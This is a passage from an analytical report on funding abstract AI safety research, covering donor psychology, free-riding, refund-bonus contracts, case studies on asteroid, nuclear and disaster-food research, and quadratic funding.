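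Even that gain may not come from the match itself. In the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, simply announcing the $10,000 gift raised slightly more than using it as a match. Huck and Rasul (2011) found a clearer difference when they wrote to Bavarian State Opera attendees asking for donations to a children's project. Mentioning that a donor had already given €60,000 raised the average gift from about €74 to €132. Using the same money as a match brought in smaller gifts than the announcement did. Perhaps a large gift reassures people that someone has checked the project, while a match lets them reach the same total by giving less.

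News that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports AI Safety Camp may therefore help the camp as much as the fund's offer to match donations. Either way, the encouragement comes from a large funder, and a 19% increase matters little to a project that raises a few hundred dollars.

Giving Multiplier, a donation website founded by the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene, encourages donors to try new charities while still supporting their favourites. A visitor names a favourite charity, picks another from a list of charities that experts consider highly effective, and chooses how to split a gift between them. The site adds money to both, and adds more when a larger share goes to the charity from the list.

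Caviola and Greene (2023) found in experiments that many people who would not abandon a favourite charity would split a gift between it and another one. Some donors would also contribute to a fund that matches these split gifts, so other small donors could in principle pay for the incentive. Giving Multiplier, the donation site Caviola and Greene created, raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. Chan and Feldman's participants likewise spread their money across charities, even when this did less good overall.

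An alignment group on such a list would benefit from the experts' endorsement and would no longer compete with a donor's favourite cause, but it would still compete with the rest of the list. All six charities in the British experiment were endorsed too, and when people had to choose between two, the long shots received only about 14% of the money.

Better writing seems to do little to increase donations. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared appeals written by people and by AI. The AI's appeals raised more, but whether a person or an AI wrote the appeal explained only about 0.2% of the variation in donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation with a human or AI adviser did not change how they divided it.

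Experiments on giving to AI safety itself are still scarce. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, states that there is virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The applicant was seeking money for such research and so had an interest in making this claim, but the experiments published so far give little reason to disagree.

### Which explanations apply to research

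People give less when they doubt that a gift will achieve anything, and they dislike paying for overhead. Both explanations have good support and should apply to abstract safety work. There is also good evidence that people give extinction low priority, but it comes only from surveys, and this low priority may affect votes more than donations.

The identifiable victim effect is much weaker than is commonly believed. Researchers demonstrated it for hungry or sick children, and even in those cases it has mostly failed to replicate. Insensitivity to numbers is real in some settings, but it depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the charity experiments again concern people in immediate need. Neither effect is a good basis for predicting how the public would respond to a research group.

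The cost of reaching people may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Karlan and List's plain letters raised about 81 cents each from the organisation's previous donors. If an alignment group's letters raised half as much, in line with the British experiment, it would have to send more than 120,000 to cover one Dovetail fellow's annual pay of about $50,000. Printing and posting them would probably cost more than they raised. The Ice Bucket Challenge avoided this cost because donors recruited one another for free.

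## Free-riding, funding thresholds and refund contracts

Even if donors had no biases and fully understood the research, some obstacles would remain, mainly free-riding. A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation to free-ride is when a risk threatens everyone.

### What a $100 gift is worth

Suppose that $1 million of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in a million. This probability is invented, since nobody can measure such a small change. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use when deciding whether a safety rule justifies its cost.

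1. A $100 gift pays for a ten-thousandth of the research, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion.
2. To the giver, this is worth $10 million divided by ten billion, or a tenth of a cent.
3. To all eight billion people alive, it is worth eight billion times as much, or $8 million.

A selfish person would keep the $100. Even someone who paid the whole $1 million would get only $10 worth of extra safety.

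The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people also have a reason to hide how much they want such a good. It is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" and let others pay. He concluded that no market could provide the right amount. The economist Alex Tabarrok quotes this argument and disputes its conclusion in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution.

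An altruistic donor who believed the invented figure should give to the research. On the same numbers, the $100 gift saves 0.8 lives on average, or one life per $125, while charities that supply malaria nets need several thousand dollars to save one. But nobody can check the invented figure, and if the research were a hundred times less effective, it would cost $12,500 a life and the nets would be the better choice.

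### Why people give anyway

Millions of people on ordinary incomes give to charity. Economists once modelled donors as pure altruists, who care only about how much of a public good exists and not about who pays for it, and those models predicted that in a large population hardly anyone except the richest would give.

James Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, explained this by adding a second motive, the satisfaction of having given, which economists call warm glow. In Andreoni's model, a person's wellbeing depends on their own spending, the total amount of the public good and, separately, the size of their own gift. A $100 gift can therefore be worth making even if it adds almost nothing to the total.

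Warm glow makes small donations possible, but it doesn't necessarily increase with impact. Someone who gives $100 to a donkey sanctuary may feel as good as someone who gives it to a project that could save lives. Karlan and Wood (2017) varied the letters that Freedom from Hunger, an anti-poverty charity, sent to its supporters. Adding scientific evidence that the charity's programmes worked made no difference to giving overall. Among recent donors, those who had previously made large gifts became more likely to give, while those who had made small gifts gave less. Karlan and Wood suggest that small gifts spread over many charities are a sign of warm glow, and that the evidence interrupted the emotional appeal.

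If that explanation is right, it is bad news for abstract safety work, whose fundraisers have little to offer except an argument about impact.

### Research that donors cannot check

A bank investigates a borrower before lending, whereas crowdfunding backers usually have only the creator's account of the project, as Tabarrok points out in Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024). But people who back a new gadget eventually find out whether it was any good. The Coolest Cooler, a crowdfunded picnic cooler, became notorious because its backers could see that it was late, disappointing or missing.

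Donors to abstract safety work may never find out whether their money helped. If it produces a paper, they can't tell whether the paper's theorem matters, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't tell them either. If a thousand projects like the invented one lowered the chance of disaster from 5% to 4.9%, for example, a world that survived would look the same with or without them.

Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them, such as some car repairs and medical treatments. The usual danger is that poor suppliers do as well as good ones, because customers never learn to avoid them. In research, other specialists can expose bad work, but a small donor has to know which specialists to trust.

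*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, concedes that funders of AI safety don't know whether a given researcher's work will be good. It suggests that donors could also pay for the missing information, for instance by funding someone to compare research directions. This would be an efficient use of money because one good comparison could serve thousands of donors. But the comparison is itself a public good, and donors would have to judge the person who made it.

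### Displacing a large funder's money

A small gift may also have no effect on the project that receives it. Suppose a foundation has decided that a laboratory needs $1 million, and small donors then raise $100,000. The foundation can cut its grant to $900,000, which leaves the laboratory no better off. A pure altruist who expected this would not give, although giving would still produce the same warm glow.

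But the foundation still has the $100,000 it saved. If it spends the money on its next-best project, the small donors have in effect paid for that project. If that project does 90% as much good, they have lost a tenth of their impact rather than all of it. A donor who cares only about AI safety loses more if the foundation spends the savings on malaria or farm animals. Funders can also avoid the problem by agreeing in advance how to share a project's costs.

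Displacement matters much less for projects that no large funder would have supported. Nobody was going to fund Rapoport's work on infra-Bayesianism, so a gift of $1,000 would have paid for $1,000 of additional research. The same is probably true of requests too small for a busy grantmaker to examine. However, a project may lack a large funder because specialists looked at it and thought it was weak. Small donors who seek out neglected projects to avoid displacement will often choose the ones they are least able to judge.

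It is also unclear how many donors think this way. One commenter on the asteroid post reported that some people outside effective altruism were surprised by the idea. In their experience, donors favour causes that seem uncontroversially good and don't save their money for niche projects.

### What a funding threshold solves

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons why people don't contribute. Their effort may be wasted if too few others join, and they may gain more by letting others do the work. In the example, a town needs a dike to hold back a flood. If too few people help, the dike fails and each helper wastes effort worth 100. If enough people help, each helper gains 900, while someone who stays at home gains 950.

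Someone who stays at home while others build a dike is free-riding. People may also stay at home because they expect nobody else to come, which isn't free-riding because there is no one else's work to benefit from. Tabarrok imagines a town where everyone would refuse, on principle, to take advantage of their neighbours. If the residents don't know this about one another, they may still all stay at home, because none of them wants to work on a dike that won't be finished.

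A funding threshold deals with this fear of wasted effort. The mayor announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up, and otherwise everyone can go home. Economists call this an assurance contract, and Experiment.com's all-or-nothing rule is one example.

The threshold leaves two difficulties. If the dike needs contributions from only some of the townspeople, each would still prefer to leave it to the others. If it needs everyone to contribute, nobody can free-ride, but the project can still fail because a person who expects even one neighbour to refuse has no reason to contribute. Tabarrok calculates that with just 25 people there are more than 33 million combinations of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, and the dike is built in only one of them.

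Thresholds also suit a project like a dike, which is useless half-built, better than mathematical research, where partial funding may still produce something. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, ran a laboratory game in which every contribution did some good and reaching a threshold brought an extra benefit. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly.

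A threat to do nothing below the threshold must also be believable. The prediction-market site Manifold once used a refund contract to try to raise 2,500 units of its play money for a dark mode. It missed the target but built the dark mode anyway. Similarly, a theorist who would keep working in the evenings without funding cannot credibly threaten to stop.

### Adding a refund bonus

Tabarrok's solution to this pessimism is the dominant assurance contract. If the project misses its target, the organiser returns each pledge and pays every pledger a bonus. In game theory, a choice is dominant if it is best whatever other people do, and the bonus can make pledging dominant.

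Suppose 100 people each value a project at $60. The organiser asks each of them for $50, promises a $5 bonus if the project fails to get enough pledges, and will go ahead only if all 100 sign. One person's gain depends on the other 99:

| | All 99 others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This person pledges | $60 − $50 = $10 | $5 |
| This person refuses | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is better in both columns. Without the bonus, both outcomes in the right-hand column would be $0, or slightly worse for someone who pledged, because pledging takes some effort. Because everyone has the same reason to pledge, the project raises $5,000 and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser must still be able to pay it, because if 99 people pledged and one refused, the bonuses would total $495.

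Now suppose the project costs only $4,000, so that 80 pledges are enough:

| Number of others who pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 78 or fewer | $5 | $0 |
| Exactly 79 | $10 | $0 |
| 80 or more | $10 | $60 |

Pledging is no longer dominant, because anyone who expects 80 others to sign does better by refusing. In the stable outcome, exactly 80 people pledge and 20 free-ride. Tabarrok points out that the project still goes ahead, whichever 80 people pledge. But everyone would like to be among the 20, and the contract does not determine who they will be.

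This could be a serious problem in a crowd of strangers. Suppose all 100 people reason alike and pledge with the same probability. Pledging and refusing are equally attractive when that probability is about 75%, and the contract then reaches 80 pledges only about 13% of the time. Without the bonus, the same calculation gives a chance close to zero.

### Tests with students

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested the idea on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, with 50 experimental dollars worth one real dollar. Each student knew privately what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. They could pledge as often as they liked and see the running total. Two projects competed for their money at the same time.

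| | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both kinds of bonus clearly did better than a plain refund, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Without a bonus, a slow start usually led to failure, because students who saw little early money were less likely to contribute later. When the bonus applied throughout, many students waited until the last seconds and sometimes misjudged the total. Paying the bonus only for early pledges reduced this problem and cost less.

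Cason and colleagues calculated that organisers who offered the early bonus and set their target about 10% above the true cost would end up with slightly more money than organisers who offered no bonus, even after paying for the failures. If they instead offered a bonus on all pledges, they would end up with much less than with no bonus.

These results are good evidence that bonuses help people coordinate, but the experiment was designed to isolate coordination from other problems. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost, usually about twice as much, and the students knew exactly what it was worth to them. Donors to abstract safety work don't know whether a project is worth more than it costs, or exactly what it is worth to them. Even in the experiment's favourable conditions, a third of the projects with the best kind of bonus failed.

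*Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) reports a later experiment on projects of uncertain quality. In it, 168 students took turns as investors and entrepreneurs, and the entrepreneurs knew whether their own project was good or bad. Investors in a good project received $3 for each $1 they put in, while investors in a bad one lost their money. If a project was bad, each investor had a one-in-four chance of receiving a warning.

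Entrepreneurs offered a bonus for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, and investors responded by backing the projects that had bonuses. Good projects were funded 45.9% of the time when entrepreneurs chose whether to offer the bonus, compared with 17.5% when the computer assigned bonuses at random. Bad projects were funded at similarly low rates in both cases.

The bonus worked as a signal because it was riskier for bad projects. Investors who had been warned about a bad project stayed away, so it was more likely to miss its target and owe the bonus. With abstract research, very few small donors would get a comparable warning. If backers can't tell a deep theorem from a trivial one, both have the same chance of reaching the target, and the bonus shows only that the researcher expects to be popular. The bonus might work better as a signal if some of the backers are specialists.

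### Campaigns with real money

Few people have used these contracts outside the laboratory. The asteroid post lists the four attempts its author knew of. One succeeded, raising $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science. Manifold's play-money campaign missed its target. So did a request for $700 to pay for house dinners in Berkeley, which commenters called a scam and possibly illegal. The fourth offered a book review if ten people paid $25 each, but only nine did.

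The post was itself a campaign by a developer in South Africa, who asked for $629 to spend a month building a website for refund-bonus contracts. After Tabarrok publicised it, the campaign raised nearly three times that amount. Donors who gave after it reached its target probably did so because they liked the idea, since they had no prospect of a bonus and their gifts no longer affected whether the work went ahead.

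The website, EnsureDone, opened in November 2023 with three projects, according to *Update #2 to “Dominant Assurance Contract Platform”*. One early campaign sought $1,000 for the company Make Sunsets to test putting sulphur into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Marginal Revolution's *World’s First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* (2024) reports that the campaign failed and its backers received their bonus. In August 2026, Tabarrok still cited laboratory experiments as the evidence that refund bonuses work.

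Part of the reason may be practical. Someone has to put up the bonus money in advance, payment companies are not set up to send customers more than they paid, and commenters on the asteroid post disagreed about whether American regulators would treat the contract as an investment.

### Who would sign

In theory, a refund contract could pay for the invented research project even if everyone were selfish. The full project costs $1 million and is worth $10 to each person on Earth. An organiser could ask 125,000 people for $8 each and go ahead only if all of them signed. Each would then pay $8 for $10 worth of safety. But a single refusal would stop the project, and if the organiser allowed for some refusals, people could again refuse and hope that others would pay.

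The 125,000 people would also have to believe that the research is worth $10 to them. The contract is designed for people who already believe this, and nothing in it would convince anyone else. In the earlier example, someone who sees no value in the project would lose $50 if it succeeded and gain $5 if it failed. That person should pledge only as a bet against the project, when its chance of success is below about 9%.

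Organisers rarely know how much people would pay, a problem that Tabarrok's paper models. Suppose each of the 100 people might value the project at anything from $0 to $120, with the average still $60. An organiser who sets the most profitable terms needs about half of them to sign, and succeeds half the time. Any one signature is unlikely to decide the outcome, so the bonus has to be about as large as the pledge to attract enough people. The bonuses paid after failures then cancel most of the income from successes.

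By Tabarrok's formula, the organiser of a project worth about $6,000 to a group of 100 people would keep about $240 on average, before paying for the project itself. With 10,000 people, the project would be worth $600,000 and the organiser would keep about $2,400. The return therefore grows with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok says. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives, in an author's comment, a related reason for doubting that these contracts can raise much money: organisers can seldom identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

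Refund contracts therefore look most useful for small groups whose members know the work and one another. A theorist who could name 100 people in the field willing to pay $500 each might use one to raise $50,000, about a year's pay at Dovetail's rate. If the campaign failed, a 10% bonus would cost the theorist up to $4,950, more than a month of that pay. A large funder could cover the bonus for far less than the salary, but the theorist would still have to find the 100 people.

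## How research on asteroids, nuclear war and food after disasters is paid for

If free-riding explains much of the shortage of small gifts for abstract safety work, research on other dangers that threaten everyone should have trouble attracting them too. Asteroids are a useful test because anyone can picture one hitting the Earth, and because a group led by astronauts once asked donors for money to find them.

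### A space telescope funded by donations

The astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart founded the B612 Foundation with two scientists in 2002. For ten years they studied how to push an asteroid off course. Science's *The Save-the-World Foundation* reports that they judged this feasible with enough warning, so the remaining problem was finding the asteroids. In June 2012 they announced Sentinel, an infrared telescope that would orbit the Sun at about the distance of Venus and find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide. Building it would cost about $250 million, and launch, operations and staff would cost about $200 million more.

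The foundation relied on rich people, though Lu described its fundraising as "crowdsourcing but on a grand level" in Physics Today's *Nonprofit group proposes asteroid-spotting space mission* (2012). Scott Hubbard, who helped plan the mission, said in April 2013 that the foundation had raised about $2 million in six to eight months, all from an inner circle of "angel investors". SpaceNews reported that the foundation wanted $30 million to $40 million a year and expected much of that money to come from wealthy individuals.

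Lu compared the cost to that of a new wing for a major art museum and hired a fundraiser who had worked for museums. There was also a precedent in astronomy. Alexander MacDonald, an economist at NASA, calculated that the Yerkes Observatory, built in the 1890s, cost a share of the American economy equal to $441 million in 2008. But Yerkes was named after the streetcar magnate who paid for it, so it was a precedent for finding one very rich donor.

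B612 never came close to its goal, as the tax filings in ProPublica's *B612 Foundation* show:

| Year | Revenue | Share of a $30 million goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.20 million | 4% |
| 2013 | $1.62 million | 5% |
| 2014 | $4.20 million | 14% |
| 2015 | $0.74 million | 2% |

The foundation raised $7.8 million over the four years, less than 2% of Sentinel's price, and spent $5.2 million of it in the same period.

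B612 also had the best publicity it could have hoped for in these years. In February 2013 an undetected asteroid about 17 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. At a congressional hearing the next month, NASA's administrator and the president's science adviser mentioned B612 seven times. Revenue rose by only about $400,000 that year. The larger rise in 2014 may have been a delayed response, but by 2015 the foundation was raising less than it had before the explosion.

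NASA had agreed in 2012 to give technical advice and to receive Sentinel's data through its antenna network, with neither side paying the other. The agreement set dates for two design reviews and a launch in December 2016. SpaceNews reported that B612 missed every milestone and that NASA ended the agreement in August 2015, having spent about $200,000 on it. B612's spokeswoman told SpacePolicyOnline that the fundraising was going well but was "hard" and slower than expected (*NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*). Two years later, the foundation had dropped Sentinel and was studying much smaller satellites (Foust 2017, *B612 Studying Smallsat Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects*).

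The promise of private money for Sentinel may have done some harm by displacing government money. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had been proposing a publicly funded asteroid telescope, NEOCam, since 2006. In Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*, the planetary scientist Timothy Swindle called Sentinel "just a distraction" if it could not fly, and other scientists feared that it would spoil NEOCam's chances. NASA said in January 2015 that it was re-examining its reliance on the private sector for such a survey. Nobody can know whether NASA would have paid for NEOCam sooner without Sentinel.

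B612 raises more than it did in the Sentinel years, with revenue of $5.6 million in 2024, nearly all from contributions. It now mainly develops software, including tools for calculating asteroids' orbits, which are no easier to picture than much AI safety research. The filings do not show how many people gave. In *2025 Year in Review Progress Briefing*, Kennedy (2025) thanks donors around the world, especially the members of three named giving circles, so larger gifts probably still matter a great deal.

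### The telescope NASA is building

NASA has since turned NEOCam into NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that will do the job B612 intended for Sentinel. GAO, the audit office of the American Congress, puts the telescope's lifetime cost at about $1.6 billion, some three and a half times the $450 million estimated for Sentinel. The designs differ and the estimates are years apart, but B612 might have needed far more than it estimated. NEO Surveyor will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready.

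In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide within 15 years. The NASA official in charge of the search told Science in 2013 that the agency had "ducked its responsibility a little bit". NASA did not commit to a budget and launch date for its asteroid-hunting telescope, NEO Surveyor, until December 2022, and twenty years after the law passed it had found 44% of the asteroids, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025).

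In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Only 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon, as The Space Review notes. Pew ran the survey eight years after B612's worst year, so attitudes may have changed in between. Still, the gap between what people want done and what they will pay for themselves looks much like the one for AI.

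### What the Planetary Society's members pay for

Small donors have helped pay for asteroid research since 1997 through the Shoemaker grants, which go mostly to skilled amateurs with their own observatories. The grants are run by the Planetary Society, a membership organisation for space enthusiasts, and funded by its members and other donors. *The Planetary Report* (2026), the society's magazine, gives its annual dues as $50. The Planetary Society (2025) reports 88 awards worth about $673,000 over 28 years, or roughly $7,600 each.

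In 2025 ten winners shared a record $87,562, equal to the dues of about 1,750 members. The grants included $8,000 for a more sensitive camera for a telescope in Namibia and $3,799 to replace a malfunctioning one at an observatory in France. *Updates from our asteroid-hunting Shoemaker NEO Grant winners* (Betts, 2025) collects reports from earlier recipients. One of them, Luca Buzzi, photographed an asteroid just before it hit the atmosphere and found that it rotated once every 2.59 seconds, the fastest spin then known. Amateurs in Kansas helped predict where another small asteroid would come down, hours after its discovery.

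Like many successful campaigns on Experiment.com, these grants buy equipment for people who already have another source of income. A panel of three specialists advises the society on the applications, so members don't have to judge them and can help pay for the Namibian telescope's camera without having heard of the telescope.

The Planetary Society's members could not have paid for Sentinel. Meeting its goal of $40 million a year would have required 800,000 people giving $50 each. ProPublica lists the society's entire revenue as $6.3 million in the year to September 2023, equivalent to $50 dues from about 126,000 people. Not all of the society's income comes from dues. Its *2025 Impact Report* records $3.2 million from a contest to find America's favourite teacher, about 37 times what the society gave to asteroid observers that year.

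The members also pay for lobbying, which may have done more for asteroid research than their grants have. In 2022 NEO Surveyor faced a $130 million cut to its planned budget for the following year. *A joint-letter in support of NEO Surveyor* (Dreier, 2022) explains that the society and another member-supported group urged Congress to reject the cut. Congress later added $50 million, although SpaceNews reported that this was too little to restore the planned 2026 launch. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, and members sent more than 83,000 messages to Congress. The Senate rejected the cuts, and The Planetary Society's *Momentum July 2026* (2026) credits its members with that result. The society has an obvious interest in that explanation, and planetary defence already had supporters in both parties. But $50 million is about eight times the society's yearly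 revenue, so lobbying would be a good use of members' money even if it only slightly changed the odds of such a decision.

### When MacArthur left nuclear security

The groups outside government that study how to prevent nuclear war came to depend heavily on a single foundation, even though nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and almost everyone can easily imagine such a war. The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. By its own estimate, it was supplying about 45% of philanthropic money for civil society groups in the field when it announced its exit in 2021. Coefficient Giving's share of the known money for AI safety is probably higher.

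The 45% may be a little high. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that MacArthur gave civil society groups $100 million between 2015 and 2020, or about $17 million a year. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes yearly totals for the whole field that average $57 million from 2016 to 2020, which would make MacArthur's share about 30%. The two estimates may not cover the same organisations. Those yearly totals had already fallen from $84 million in 2018 to $27 million in 2021, so other funders must have been giving less as well.

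MacArthur left the field because a review found no clear route to its goal of halting the production of new material for nuclear bombs, not because the danger had passed. A foundation that wants measurable progress may lose patience with this sort of work, and progress in theoretical AI research is even harder to measure.

MacArthur spent $30 million on a final three-year programme before leaving the field, and part of this helped important organisations look for other money. Alexandra Toma (2022) put the remaining gap at about $5 million a year after counting new funders such as Longview, which advises wealthy donors. If the original gap was the $10 million a year that MacArthur spent on its final programme, new funders had covered about half of it. Toma also argued that large commitments over several years give organisations a freedom that small, restricted grants don't, and that the field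 would still be neglected if the gap were filled.

An evaluation published by the MacArthur Foundation found that many core organisations had made progress on their finances, but that the programme had ended at a sensitive moment, with global risks rising. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that nuclear security had the most acute problems of the areas MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other funders. Closing a $5 million annual gap with $50 gifts would take 100,000 donors a year.

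### Food after a global catastrophe

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people could eat if a nuclear winter, a severe pandemic or a breakdown of infrastructure cut off normal supplies. Its work costs much less than a space telescope. In 2025 its co-founder David Denkenberger asked for $800,000 over the year and warned that ALLFED would have to halve its budget without new support. If that sum was roughly the half at risk, the full budget was about $1.6 million. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, attributed the shortfall to funders' growing preference for AI safety.

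The appeal evidently didn't raise enough. By November ALLFED had halved its team and programmes, and *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (2025) asked for about $400,000, on top of what ALLFED expected from major funders, to keep the core team and main projects going for a year. It explained that since 2024 most funders of work on global catastrophes had moved the vast majority of their efforts to AI and to biological dangers that AI might worsen. A small group of donors offered to match gifts up to a total of $20,000. If fully used, the match would bring in $40,000 including the original gifts, about a tenth of what ALLFED needed.

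ALLFED posted both appeals on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI safety groups also look for donors. One reader reported making a small donation, and another explained how New Zealanders could give and claim a tax deduction. ALLFED would have needed 4,000 donations of $100 each. AI safety gained when funders' interests shifted, but a theorist who depends on the same few funders could end up in ALLFED's position if those interests shift again.

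### Comparing the cases

The difficulty is clearly not special to AI. The cases differ in ways that might explain why only one of them has lasting support from small donors:

| | Sum needed | Is the danger easy to picture? | Existing membership | State agency with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | $450 million | Yes | No | Yes, but it had no telescope |
| Shoemaker grants | About $7,600 each | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it pays for the main surveys |
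| Nuclear policy research | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes | Some groups | Governments, though seldom for outside critics |
| ALLFED | $400,000 to $800,000 a year | Partly | No | No obvious one |
| A theorist working on AI safety | About $50,000 a year | No | No | In part, such as Britain's AI Security Institute |

Sentinel had a vivid danger, famous astronauts and an explosion in the news, but it still raised less than 2% of its price. One such case is enough to show that vividness doesn't guarantee funding, so making AI risk more vivid would probably not be enough to fund research on it. A modest budget isn't enough either. ALLFED needed less in a year than B612 raised in most of the Sentinel years, and it still had to halve its team.

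The five cases in the table cannot show which of the four conditions matters most. The Shoemaker grants are the only clear success and the only case with all four, so any one condition might be essential or irrelevant. Sentinel and the Shoemaker grants are the best pair to compare because they concern the same danger, but they differ in cost and in whether a membership already existed. The selection is also uneven, because reporters covered Sentinel and MacArthur's exit when something had gone wrong, while a club that pays for a little research each year may leave few public records.

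Abstract safety work most resembles ALLFED, since both have small budgets and no members. The Planetary Society does have members, who join because they enjoy space and who get a magazine and pictures of other planets for their $50. Their dues also help pay for protecting the Earth from asteroids, but that is not their main reason for joining. A similar society for AI theory could fund one Dovetail fellow for a year if a thousand people paid the same dues, but it would first have to find that many people who would enjoy belonging to it.

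## Quadratic funding: how it works and what its rounds have paid for

Under quadratic funding, 32 people giving $50 each could fund a Dovetail fellow for a year, which would otherwise take a thousand people giving that amount. Their gifts would total $1,600, but the fellow would receive $51,200 under the formula, and a sponsor would have to supply the other $49,600.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed the formula for sponsors who want to pay for public goods but don't know which ones to choose. Quadratic funding is a compromise between a plain match, which would let the richest donors direct most of the money, and a simple vote, which would give someone who cares intensely about a project no more influence than someone who barely cares.

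### The formula

The calculation for each project has three steps:

1. Take the square root of every contribution.
2. Add the square roots together.
3. Square the total.

A project with contributions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ receives (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)². Suppose four people give $25 each. Each square root is 5, the four add up to 20, and 20 squared is 400, so the project receives $400. The donors gave $100 of that, and the sponsor pays the other $300. If one person gives the whole $100, the sponsor adds nothing, because squaring the square root of 100 gives 100.

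This formula was chosen for the effect of one more dollar. If one of the four people gives $26 instead of $25, the project's total rises by about $4.

Now suppose all four are selfish. Under ordinary giving, a dollar given adds a dollar to the project, so each person stops when another dollar of funding is worth less than $1 to them. It may still be worth nearly $1 to each of the other three, so the project gets too little. Under the formula, each person keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only 25 cents to them. That dollar is then worth $1 to the four of them together, which is the point where spending ought to stop.

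Buterin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of donors, even if some care much more than others. Each donor stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth to them the square root of their own gift divided by the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, and these fractions always add up to 1.

Many people would pay their share of a public good if everyone else did, and the same formula also follows from that attitude. Buterin and colleagues looked for a rule under which each extra dollar from someone who provides a tenth of a project's support would raise the project's total by $10. Adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result does this, and it gives no subsidy to a project with only one donor.

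### Two projects and one pool

Most sponsors cannot pay whatever the formula demands. They set aside a fixed pool and scale every subsidy down by the same factor. Suppose a sponsor has $100,000 for a fossil dig and an alignment project, and each has raised $2,000:

| | Fossil dig | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 200 of $10 | 8 of $250 |
| Total under the formula | $400,000 | $16,000 |
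| Subsidy (total minus gifts) | $398,000 | $14,000 |
| Share of a $100,000 pool | about $96,600 | about $3,400 |

A plain match would have given each project $50,000. Quadratic funding magnifies breadth of appeal, and abstract safety work has very little of it.

This result follows from the theory of free-riding. Two hundred people who share a benefit are more tempted to let others pay than eight people are, so their gifts understate the benefit by more. But the formula counts only people who give. If the alignment project succeeds, it may benefit billions of people, nearly all of whom have never heard of it, yet the formula sets the match as if the eight donors were the only beneficiaries.

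Finding more backers would help the alignment project much more than getting larger gifts from existing ones. If its eight backers doubled their gifts, donations would total $4,000 and the project's share of the pool would rise to about $6,600. If eight new people gave $250 each instead, donations would also total $4,000, but the project would receive about $13,100 from the pool. With eighty people giving $25 each, it would receive about $28,400 from the pool on only $2,000 in donations.

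The formula also gives less to a field when its donors are split between projects. If four of the eight backed one theory of agents and four backed a rival theory, the two projects would qualify for a total of $6,000 in subsidies instead of $14,000. This disadvantages theorists, who often each have their own research programme.

A sponsor could soften these effects by using exponents closer to one. Raising each gift to the power of two-thirds, and the sum of the results to the power of one and a half, would give the alignment project about $12,200. Buterin and colleagues advise against this because it would underfund goods that benefit many people slightly and make cheating more profitable for small groups.

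### What the proof assumes

The proof that quadratic funding is efficient depends on several conditions:

- Donors care only about their own benefit, and they know how much each project is worth to them.
- The value of one project does not depend on whether another receives funding.
- Each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before it.
- Every donor is a separate, identifiable person, and donors do not coordinate.
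- The sponsor can pay the full subsidy, and donors ignore what it costs.

The proof also measures benefits in dollars, so a rich person's willingness to pay counts for more than a poor person's. Buterin and colleagues set this aside by assuming that society has already distributed money fairly.

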